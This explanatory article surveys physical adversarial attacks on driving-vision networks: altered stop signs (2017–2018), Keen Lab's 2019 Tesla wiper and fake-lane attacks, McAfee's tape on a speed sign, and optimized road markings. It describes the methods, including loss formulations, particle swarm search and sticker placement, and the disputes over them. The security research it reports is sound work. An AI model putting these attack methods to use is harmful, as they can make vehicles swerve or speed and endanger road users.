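# Tencent Keen Security Lab's Tesla research and the debate over physical adversarial attacks

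## Altered stop signs and the dispute over them, 2017 to 2018

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err, and most of the research concerns images. To make a physical adversarial example, the designer changes an object in the world, such as a road sign or a road surface, rather than the digital image. Such objects became a safety question once cars began to steer and brake using camera images. In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, reported that a few small stickers on the road could make a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. By then, researchers had been arguing for almost two years, mostly about stop signs, over whether such results threatened anyone in traffic.

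### From a changed image to a changed object

Early work on adversarial attacks was entirely digital. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the right label. To find such a change, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. This is a white-box attack if it is designed with knowledge of the model's internal workings, and a black-box attack if it is designed without it. The paper also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, an effect called transfer. A black-box attacker can therefore build a substitute model and design an attack on it that may also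 work on the target.

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out the pictures and gave them to a classifier, a model that labels an image already cropped to one object. The classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them. But the phone had pointed roughly straight at the page, in ordinary indoor light. Conditions are harsher for a camera on a moving car, because the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, its angle shifts, and the light depends on the weather. The camera may not record very faint changes, and a printer gets some colours wrong. The attacker also cannot alter the background behind the sign, whereas most digital attacks spread their changes over the whole picture.

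Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois thought these obstacles were close to decisive. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they attacked YOLO, a widely used detector. A detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must also find the objects in a whole scene. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With the most effective of their three attacks, YOLO found the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones at the shorter distance and 96% as often at the longer. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one print for a sports ball in two frames but otherwise performed about the same on altered and unaltered prints. They argued that an error confined to a narrow range of distances would do little harm, since a car could take a majority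 vote over successive frames.

That paper's title overstated its evidence. The attack pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including many unrelated to stop signs, and Lu and colleagues conceded that this probably weakened it. They had shown that existing attacks failed when the sign was viewed from a moving car, but they left open whether someone could build a better one.

Athalye (2017) responded within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, and first confirmed the weakness. A classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye then computed the change over many randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted copies at once, so that its effect did not depend on any single view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) extended this method to solid objects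 in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They photographed a 3D-printed turtle 100 times from many sides, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. In general, the change had to be larger to work across a wider range of views.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the same principle to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do, assumed an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. This attacker knows the classifier's internal workings (the white-box assumption) and can stick things on the sign, but cannot access the car's electronics. The researchers defended the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker might reverse-engineer a car's model and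 that people who build defences need to know what the strongest attacker can do.

The researchers started with photographs of stop signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They added variety by cropping, brightening and distorting the photographs on a computer. Next they computed a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured concentrating it in a few places, and this identified the vulnerable areas. They laid a mask over these areas, shaped like graffiti or a few plain blocks, and recomputed the change inside the mask only. Then they printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on a real sign.

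The second computation looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda \lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The first term is the size of the change. $M_x$ is the mask, a grid of ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets how much the size counts. The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each sticker colour, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour the printer can match exactly adds nothing. The third term is the expected loss over many views. Each $x_i$ is one picture of a stop sign, $T_i$ gives the stickers the same tilt and size as the sign in that picture, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $J$ measures how far its output is from $y^*$, the wrong label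 the attacker wants. Minimising this average means finding one set of stickers that produces the wrong label from nearly every viewpoint.

The group built two classifiers to attack. The main one was a small network that sorted US road signs into 17 kinds and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. It classified a stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in all the lab images, which were taken from fifteen positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, filmed with a phone on a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The margin was sometimes thin. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier assigned 37% to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign. Stickers spelling LOVE and HATE worked from only ten of the fifteen positions.

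In all these tests, the researchers cropped each picture to the sign before giving it to the classifier. The only car in the experiment carried the phone. Public accounts omitted the cropping. *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on the well-known security blog Schneier on Security, described the result as an attack on "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars".

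### The objection from detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues in the Illinois group argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that an attack on a sign classifier is of no interest in itself, because "no application requires classification of close cropped images of road signs". A car's camera captures the whole street, and software has to find the sign in it. The group ran the pictures and videos of the altered signs through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

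They gave several reasons. Cropping an image tightly and rescaling it to a standard size cancels most of the effect of distance and tilt, so the stickers' apparent robustness to both might have come from the cropping. A detector draws its own boxes around objects inexactly, so a pattern would have to work wherever it fell in the box. The classifier had also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which left few pixels to change.

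The cropping explains only part of the effect. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the test with partly random crops, the stickers still produced the intended label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time. Those crops still contained most of the sign, however, which made the attack easier than it would be in a view of a whole street. Whatever the role of cropping, the stickers did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Nobody had designed the stickers against either detector, so the result showed that the attack did not transfer to them. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

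That held for about two months. In December 2017 three of the four sceptics reported fooling a detector themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised patterns directly against Faster R-CNN. All three of their stop-sign patterns worked reliably when pasted digitally into video. On printed signs only the most extreme pattern worked well, and only in some settings. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN missed the brighter print of that pattern in 34 of 35 frames, while it found a smaller ordinary sign in 29 of 35. It detected the darker print again at close range, in 8 of 11 frames. Against the sky, it missed the ordinary sign in most of the brighter frames too, so that comparison shows little. Small stickers fooled the detector only occasionally, even in digital tests.

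In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), on the other side of the dispute, had more success with stickers. They reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that two printed strips kept YOLO from detecting a real stop sign until the camera was close, probably too late to brake. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they gave a full account and explained what they had changed. The newer detector YOLO v2 divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid, predicts five boxes for each cell, and scores each box for 80 kinds of object. The new loss is the highest stop-sign score in any box. If it falls below the detection threshold, the sign is missing from the output. Early versions had failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so the researchers now placed and rotated it at random during the computation. They also replaced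 the penalty on size with one that favours smooth patches, because fine speckle fades with distance.

They called this a disappearance attack. It is a type of hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected. The figures below are the shares of video frames in which the detector detected no stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
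| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The attack on YOLO v2 was white-box. The Faster R-CNN figures measure transfer, since the group ran the same videos through that detector without having used it to design the attack. The results showed that a physical object could fool a detector and, to some extent, one the attacker had not studied. Outdoors, however, the stickers transferred in fewer than one frame in five. The 40.2% for the poster may also overstate the attack's effect. The results include no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, and Faster R-CNN reported only objects detected with at least 80% confidence, so it might have missed the sign in some frames even without the poster. The videos also began 30 feet from the sign, while the earlier drive-by tests had begun at about 250 feet.

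Eykholt and colleagues said they had attacked the detector in isolation. A car processes a detector's output further before acting and would normally rely on a majority of frames. Causing an error in the model's output is a model-level success. Nobody had yet used a stop sign to demonstrate a system-level success, which is a change in what the whole vehicle does or shows. Tests of these sign attacks on production cars came later.

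The same paper contained a smaller experiment with the opposite aim, an early appearing attack, which makes a system detect an object that is not there. The group stuck several copies of a printed patch on an office wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They named this a creation attack and called the results preliminary because the rate varied with the size of the patch, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. Keen Lab later carried out another appearing attack with its false lane on the road.

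### Who would attack a stop sign?

While both camps argued about whether the attack could work, five researchers at Google Brain and Princeton asked whether anyone would have a reason to use it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only by a tiny amount, and many justified this assumption on security grounds. The five researchers looked for a real product that someone would want to attack under such a restriction and found none. Actual attackers can make much larger changes. People who illegally stream boxing matches openly crop and reframe the video because their viewers do not mind, and spammers compose their images from scratch.

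The restriction had come partly from the definition. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a slightly altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of an input $x$ that the model handles correctly, with the distance $\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert$ very small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this definition. Gilmer and colleagues preferred the broad sense in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which includes any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. The choice matters a good deal for road signs, because black and white blocks on a stop sign are a small change only if one counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each has changed. A defence against faint changes to every pixel may not help against such blocks at all.

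An attacker who can make large changes to a sign can also do something simpler. Gilmer and colleagues argued that if there is an easier route to the same harm, one that requires no labelling error, research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for the security of that system. The stop sign was their leading case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. They printed a photograph of a fallen stop sign and noted that this attack works every time, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and spurious signs even without an attacker. A classifier that resists faint changes but reads ordinary signs less well is therefore not obviously safer.

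The best argument for altering a stop sign with stickers, rather than knocking it down or covering it, is stealth. The stickers imitated graffiti because drivers ignore graffiti, whereas a fallen sign is conspicuous and somebody will presumably put it back up. Gilmer and colleagues granted that a subtler attack may go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny, but they did not accept that an attacker needs subtlety. The stop-sign papers describe in some detail what the attacker knows and can do, but contain very little on why anyone would choose a laborious and uncertain method instead of putting a bag over the sign.

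In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow from the Google Brain group, likewise remarked in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. They nevertheless defended work on small changes, because a model that fails against those will almost certainly fail against the larger ones available to a real attacker. They also argued that attacking models is useful even if no real attacker exists. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. On that view, the stickers are useful for testing the detector even if nobody ever puts them on a real sign.

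## What Keen Lab did to a Tesla in 2019, and how Tesla answered

In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab's white paper *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* reported attacks that changed what a production car did. Every earlier stop-sign study had measured only a model's output.

Keen Lab looks for security flaws in cars and other connected products and reports them to the manufacturers. It had broken into Teslas before 2019. Its *Car Hacking Research* (2016) announced remote control of an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving, and its *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) announced a second remote attack on newer firmware.

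This time Keen Lab tested a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The software was about a year old when the white paper appeared. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which means it steers and controls speed, but a human must watch and be ready to take over.

One of the attacks was an ordinary software intrusion that didn't involve fooling a neural network. The team broke into the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and steered the car with a video-game controller. They could turn the wheel freely when the car was parked or moving at high speed with adaptive cruise control on. According to Keen Lab, Tesla's firmware 2018.24 fixed the flaw that had given the team full control of the computer in version 2018.6.1.

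That control, known as root access, also helped the team prepare the two attacks on the cameras. On their own car, the researchers could study the programs that process camera images, substitute an image of their choice just before it reached the neural network, and record the network's output. The threat model is an attacker who breaks into one Tesla to learn how it behaves, then attacks another without breaking into it, only by placing objects where its cameras will see them.

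### Starting the wipers on a dry windscreen

Automatic wipers traditionally rely on an optical sensor that measures how much light the windscreen reflects, since raindrops change the amount. Tesla instead used a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view to capture the windscreen, and a neural network to turn the image into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers called the rainy score. Another program sets the wiper speed based on this score, the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions. The researchers counted an attack on the network as successful once the score passed a threshold, and gave 0.25 as an example.

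The usual way to raise such a score is to follow the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. Computing the gradient directly requires access to the network's internal workings. Tesla had compiled some of the layers into code that the team could not interpret, so they treated the network as a black box. They could still estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the score, but each trial meant uploading an image to the car and waiting at least a second. The camera images measured 1280 by 960 pixels, so testing every pixel once would have taken two weeks and produced only one gradient. An attack normally needs many. The researchers tried several published methods that take shortcuts, but these were also too slow. Training a substitute network and relying on its attacks to transfer to Tesla's also required too many trials.

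They turned to particle swarm optimization, which needs only the scores. They began with 50 random noise patterns, each the size of the whole image. In every round, the car scored all 50, and each pattern then moved towards a combination of the best version it had reached so far and the best version any of the 50 had reached. In the standard form of the algorithm, pattern $x_i$ moves by a step $v_i$:

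$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1\,(p_i - x_i) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the pattern's best version and $g$ is the best in the swarm. The random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$, redrawn each time, keep the search from becoming too narrow, and the constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weight of each term. At one second per trial, a round takes a little under a minute.

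One run raised an image's rainy score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, though the team could hardly see the change. When they loaded the altered image into the car with the automatic setting on, the wipers started working fast.

No one could build that pattern in the physical world, because it required control over every pixel the camera recorded. When the researchers confined the noise to a patch, the score fell but stayed above the threshold. However, they could not reproduce the patch's shape and brightness with a real object. The wiper network uses the whole picture because water can appear anywhere on the windscreen. Attacks on road signs are easier in this respect, since only the area around the sign matters.

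The team solved this by running the search in front of the camera. They placed a screen before the car, displayed a pattern, let the fisheye camera capture it, and used the resulting score to choose the next pattern. The score therefore already included the effects of the screen and lens, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had needed to simulate viewing angles and a printer's colours when they designed their stop-sign stickers. Scattered black and white dots barely raised the score, probably because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics texture used to imitate stone, water or living cells, worked better. It shades each point by its distance from the nearest of many scattered points. Shown on a television, the pattern had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

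There is much less evidence for the screen attack than for the digital one. Keen Lab did not publish a score, a distance or the number of trials for it. The team suggested that an attacker could use a roadside display or one of the advertising screens in the rear windows of Chinese taxis, but did not describe testing either. The fisheye lens already made the screen look much smaller in the camera image, and a screen on another vehicle would presumably look smaller still. The error itself may not have been very strange. The researchers suspected that the network responded mainly to texture, and if so, it could quite naturally mistake a pattern that resembles water for rain.

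### Erasing a lane line and inventing one

The second camera attack targeted lane detection, the part of the driving software that finds lane lines in the camera image. In this version of Autopilot, one large network performed this task and many others. It produced a grid of 640 by 416 values showing where it had found lane lines. Other programs joined the detected points into lines, discarded likely false detections and placed the rest on an internal map, which the steering software used.

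The team first tried a hiding attack, to make a real line disappear. They used a black-box search to alter the left lane line and the area around it in a camera image. Heavy noise removed the line from the network's output, while lighter noise left the output almost unchanged. Patches placed around the line also worked, first in the image and then on a real road, where the car's central display showed only the right-hand line. But these patches were the smallest change the team had managed, and they judged that a driver would still notice them. They concluded that the lane detection was robust and would be difficult to disable on a moving Tesla with unobtrusive markings. They guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. The Register's *You could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into traffic with a few stickers* (2019) reported the vanished line but left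 out the team's conclusion that the lane detection was robust.

The network's ability to recognise a lane line from worn remnants suggested an appearing attack, in which a few marks might make it detect a line that wasn't there. The researchers painted three tiny squares into a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then pasted small stickers on the ground at a real junction and drove across it with Autosteer, the steering function of Autopilot, switched on.

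Lane lines usually stop at a junction and resume on the far side. The software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right and steered left to follow them. By the middle of the junction, the center line on the far side, which should have been on the car's left, was on its right. The software took it for the right-hand edge of the lane, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

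Keen Lab illustrated this with a diagram and a photograph from inside the car, and released a video. The white paper does not give the number of trials, the success rate or the speed for the lane test, or describe how the car crossed the same junction without the stickers. One success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work at another junction or in different light.

Four months later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane "in real driving conditions". They worked for the car-electronics supplier Harman and were presenting their own test of a commercial sign-reading system as the first of its kind. Keen Lab's stickers did change a moving car's steering, but the lab did not report whether other vehicles were on the road, so the remark is fair only if it refers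 to ordinary traffic.

Even a single success went beyond the stop-sign work, because Keen Lab attacked a commercial network whose workings Tesla kept secret, in a moving production car. The attack succeeded at the system level, since the network's error changed where the car drove. Some of the press missed the difference. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* that Dawn Song, one of Eykholt's co-authors, had used stickers "to trick a self-driving car", but that experiment did not involve a self-driving car.

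### Does the fake lane count as an adversarial example?

The white paper's abstract credits an improved optimization algorithm for the attacks on both the wipers and lane recognition. This is true of erasing a line, but the account of the fake lane mentions no algorithm, and the team seem to have chosen the squares by hand. An algorithm for placing markings came in 2021 with *Too Good to Be Safe*, a study by Jing, Tang and colleagues, some of them Keen Lab members. It returned to the same car model and software version, and described placing markings by trial and error as labour-intensive and error-prone.

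Hand-placed stickers count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, but not necessarily under others. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, defended the broad definition in his 2018 talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, though he granted that the field had not agreed on one. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by whether an adversary supplied the input, so a computer need not have found it. Goodfellow also pointed out that an adversarial example may fail. If only successful ones counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. No such error rate is available for the stickers.

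The narrow definition, which *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) went back to as the term's original meaning, is harder to meet because it requires the change to be imperceptible. Keen Lab's digital wiper image comes close, but the stickers don't, because anyone who looks at the road can see them, even if a driver would probably ignore them.

The network also may not have made a mistake, since the stickers, like a dashed lane line, were a row of marks on the road. If the team had painted a full, convincing line across the junction, a human driver might have followed it too, and the attack would have been more like knocking down a stop sign than fooling a model. Reading the stickers as a line was an error of machine vision only if a person would not have read them the same way. Keen Lab called the stickers inconspicuous, which makes it plausible that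 a person would not have, but the lab reported no test with drivers.

Later researchers distinguished Keen Lab's stickers from computed patterns. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) classed the stickers as a "drawing-lane-line attack", less effective than an optimized road patch but a more severe weakness because they are so easy to place. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues objected that Keen Lab had not generated the stickers systematically and had placed them where there were no lane lines, a condition lane-centring systems are not designed for. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because lane lines are often missing at junctions and Autosteer stayed on while the car crossed the one in Keen Lab's test.

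The classification affects the remedy. If the network made an error, Tesla could try to train it better. If the network correctly found marks that someone had put on the road, the fault lies in how the rest of the software used them, which is mostly what Keen Lab criticized.

### Tesla's reply

Keen Lab's blog post *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which has the same title as the white paper, reproduced Tesla's response to each finding. On the steering takeover, Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before Keen Lab reported this research, and had never seen a customer affected. On the wipers, it replied that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, "nor is it a safety or security issue". It added that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could always use the manual one.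 On the lanes, it argued that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings and that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can easily take over by steering or braking and should always be ready to.

Tesla still praised the work. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted on 1 April 2019, "Solid work by Keen, as usual", The Register reported. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, a Tesla spokesperson said the report did not qualify for an award from the company's bug bounty programme, which paid up to $15,000 for security flaws, but praised the "extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill" behind it. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that the stickers were more like a booby trap than a bug, and that it would be extremely difficult to set a limit for this kind of intervention.

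Tesla's answer about the wipers was reasonable, since wipers that start on dry glass are a nuisance and the only demonstration used a screen right in front of the car. Its answer about the lanes is more open to dispute. Tesla did not deny that the stickers had misled the car, but it treated the attentive driver as part of the system, as Level 2 automation is supposed to work. On that view, the system fails only if the driver fails too. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* pointed out that drivers do fail. Californian police had arrested a Tesla driver the year before for allegedly falling asleep drunk at the wheel, and the US National Transportation Safety Board had partly blamed a fatal Model S crash on insufficient system controls. Even an alert driver needs time to notice that the car is leaving its lane, and researchers began comparing such attacks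 with human reaction times in 2020.

The objection that someone had altered the road applies to every physical attack, so it cannot settle whether this one matters. It is a reasonable point about motive, similar to the one Gilmer and colleagues had made about stop signs. But stickers cost less than most other ways of staging a crash, and they are less conspicuous than a fallen sign. Roads also collect stray paint and debris without any attacker, and software that detects a lane line in a few small squares may detect one there too.

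Keen Lab argued that the weakness lay in the design. In its experiment, the car seemed to steer using only the lane lines its cameras detected, which the team considered unsafe on roads with oncoming traffic. Software that could recognise the oncoming lane should have ignored any line leading into it, however clearly the network had detected that line. This would also avoid having to make the network less sensitive to faint marks, which would probably weaken its good performance on worn lines.

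The claim that steering depended on lane lines alone went somewhat further than the evidence. The team had not analysed the steering software, and they had found checks elsewhere in the program that were meant to prevent incorrect detections. Their test showed that whatever safeguards existed did not prevent the error at that junction. Tesla did not mention any change to the lane or wiper software in its published replies. The Register asked the company whether it had fixed either, and reported that this was unclear.

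## Speed-sign tape and road markings, 2020 to 2021

Eleven months after Keen Lab changed a Tesla's behaviour by altering the road, the research group at the security company McAfee did so by altering a sign. Its post, *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), covers 18 months of work. The group began by reproducing the stop-sign attacks of Eykholt and colleagues and ended by making a Tesla accelerate towards 85 mph after it misread a 35 mph sign.

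### From a webcam to a strip of tape

The researchers first built their own classifier for webcam images and computed a set of stickers that made it label a stop sign as "Added Lane". Cars at the time took no automatic action at stop signs, so the team switched to speed-limit signs, which some cars did read. The classifier worked well on signs that were partly covered or had randomly placed stickers, but carefully placed stickers made it read a 35 mph sign as 45. The attack also transferred to three well-known image classifiers.

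They then tried stickers on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. These cars read signs with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye, built around its EyeQ3 chip. Four stickers made the Model X read 35 as 85, and the result was easy to repeat. The team kept reducing the number of stickers to see when the attack would fail, but one strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, was enough when it extended the middle bar of the 3.

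McAfee presented this as a test of whether an attack on an open model would transfer to a closed one. The tape is weak evidence of transfer, because anyone who compares a 3 with an 8 could have thought of it, whereas the webcam classifier had required several stickers in particular places. The four stickers may have worked on the car simply because they too made the 3 look like an 8. In the team's published example, the classifier read the sign as 45 and the car read it as 85, which also suggests that the two systems were making different mistakes.

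A wrong number on the dashboard is already a small system-level success, but the team wanted the car to act on it. They learned from owners' forums and Tesla's release notes that Speed Assist could pass the speed limit to the cruise control. When the driver double-tapped the lever to switch on cruise control, the car set its target to 85 mph and accelerated. This seemed to work only when the driver first engaged cruise control, so a car already cruising past the sign would not have sped up. Stumpf (2020) pointed out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the driver ended the test at 50 mph and that the cruise control would still have responded to a car in front.

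The tape attack worked on the EyeQ3 camera, which Tesla fitted from September 2014 to October 2016. Keen Lab's car had the later system, Tesla's own software on Nvidia hardware. The tape and the road stickers therefore exposed weaknesses in two different companies' products, and neither result is much evidence about the other. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable to the tape attack. The same chip was in cars from Audi, Mazda, Nissan and others, perhaps 5.7 million vehicles in all, but he knew of no similar test on them.

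McAfee reported that the tape did not seem to affect a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though its team had tested that car only briefly. It also reported that the newest Teslas did not appear to read speed signs at all. The researchers thought someone could feasibly cause harm this way but called the work "highly academic at this time". They had told Tesla and Mobileye about the findings in the autumn of 2019. Neither company announced a plan to change the older cars.

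### Does it count if a person could misread the sign?

Mobileye told Gizmodo that it did not consider this an adversarial attack, because the altered signs "can confuse a human eye". That is hard to accept as a matter of definition. Someone designed the tape to make the camera err, and the broad definition of an adversarial example requires nothing more, whether or not a person would err too.

The question is still reasonable, and a similar one arises over Keen Lab's fake lane. If the tape turns the 3 into an 8, the camera read the sign correctly and a better network would not help. Gizmodo's reporter answered with the McAfee team's remark that many people who saw the taped sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. But that remark doesn't show what speed they read, because a person who took it for a genuine 85 mph sign would not have noticed an alteration either. The team did not report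 asking drivers to read the sign from a moving car.

Mobileye's objection also leaves out what the car does with the reading. A driver who misread the digit would probably not accelerate to 85 on an ordinary 35 mph road, because the road makes that number implausible. The Tesla had no check that prevented this. In the rest of its statement, quoted in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Mobileye said it had designed the system to support human drivers, and autonomous vehicles would also use crowdsourced maps and other data to make the camera's information more reliable. This is close to Keen Lab's criticism of the lane software, which was that the car should not act on one camera reading that other information contradicts. The fault was arguably Tesla's as much as Mobileye's, since Tesla had connected the sign reading to the cruise control.

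### Computing a fake lane

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues fooled Tesla's cameras with projected images instead of tape or stickers. The car treated the images as real objects. Jing and colleagues, who included members of Keen Lab, objected that such projections work only in the dark and are easy for a driver to notice. In their own paper, they returned to using stickers on the road in daylight.

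It also returned to the car model and software version of the 2019 experiments. That software was about three years old when the paper appeared in August 2021. The new part was the method. Instead of the team placing markings by hand, a computer searched for the least visible marking that would still produce a strong fake lane. It gave each candidate $x$ a score:

$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}$$

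The numerator, $V_{\text{lane}}$, is the visibility of the fake lane. The network outputs an image in which brighter pixels mean more confidence that a lane line is there, and $V_{\text{lane}}$ is the total brightness of the lane pixels. The denominator is the visibility of the marking, calculated as the number of camera pixels it covers multiplied by how much it brightens them. A faint, thin strip that produces a bright lane therefore scores highly.

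The candidates were not patterns of pixels. Each was a list of eight quantities, such as the strip's length and width in centimetres, its distance ahead of the camera and to the side, its angle and its brightness. A standard camera model converted these into a position in the image. A point $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres up and $Z$ metres ahead appears at

$$u=F_x\frac{X}{Z}+c_x,\qquad v=c_y-F_y\frac{Y}{Z}$$

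where $F_x$ and $F_y$ depend on the lens and $(c_x,c_y)$ is the centre of the image. The program painted the strip there, passed the altered image to the car's network and read off the score. Unlike with the digital wiper pattern, anyone with a tape measure could lay out the winning strip on the road, although its exact brightness was hard to control.

The team fixed the number of strips and their angle, and compared five search algorithms for choosing the other quantities. Particle swarm optimization, which Keen Lab had used in its wiper research, found the best scores. In a further comparison, it reached a score of 450 after 87 trials on the network, while starting with a large marking and shrinking one dimension at a time reached only 369 after 1,262 trials.

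In three of five test scenes, the best strip was 1 cm wide. One of these was 117 cm long, lay more than 15 metres ahead and brightened the road by only 12 steps on a scale of 255. With the strip in place, the network detected a clear lane where it had previously detected none. On dirty ground, strips had to be brighter and scored lower.

On a real road, the researchers laid either one white strip, 1.5 m long and 1 cm wide, or two strips of 40 cm each. The network detected the strips as a lane as the car approached, in both bright and dim conditions, although turning them at an angle weakened the effect. The white stickers were brighter than the computed optimum, which made them more conspicuous. The team judged that drivers could hardly notice them, but did not test this with drivers. The score can't replace such a test because it measures visibility in the camera image, and a person's attention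 also depends on whether a mark looks out of place.

Jing and colleagues then drove through a crossroads at about 40 km/h with Autosteer on. The car followed the fake lane 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. Like Keen Lab in 2019, they reported no success rate for this test.

Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer, and stressed that the driver should still pay full attention. It did not mention any plan to fix the weakness. The researchers proposed several remedies, including rejecting lines much thinner than real lane markings, warning the driver when a detected line looks abnormal, and using satellite positioning or radar to tell when the car is in the wrong lane.

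### Attacking a road that has lane lines

Sato and colleagues criticized Keen Lab's stickers for lacking a systematic method and for being tested where there were no lane lines. The computer search addressed only the first criticism, since Jing and colleagues' car also swerved at a crossroads where the lines stop. They left attacks on real lane lines to future work.

Sato and colleagues, who presented their work at the same conference in August 2021, attacked roads with intact lines. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models using a dashboard camera. This was a white-box attack because the code is public. They imagined an attacker who dresses as a road worker and lays an adhesive patch, like those used to cover cracks, printed with a pattern that resembles dirt. The pattern uses only shades of grey and stays darker than the lane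 lines. If the patch covers a line, the attacker reprints the line in its original place.

Attacking a moving car is harder than fooling a network once. Sato and colleagues calculated that OpenPilot's limit on how fast the wheel can turn allows one bad frame to shift the car by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph, so the patch has to work in frame after frame. Each time it succeeds, the car moves a little, and the next frame shows the patch from a different position. To simulate this, the researchers inserted the patch into a recording of the road, ran the lane software to get a steering command, computed where that would take the car, and shifted the next frame to match. They could not directly optimise the steering angle because parts of the steering software are not differentiable, so they made the path between the two detected lines bend as sharply as possible, which has nearly the same effect.

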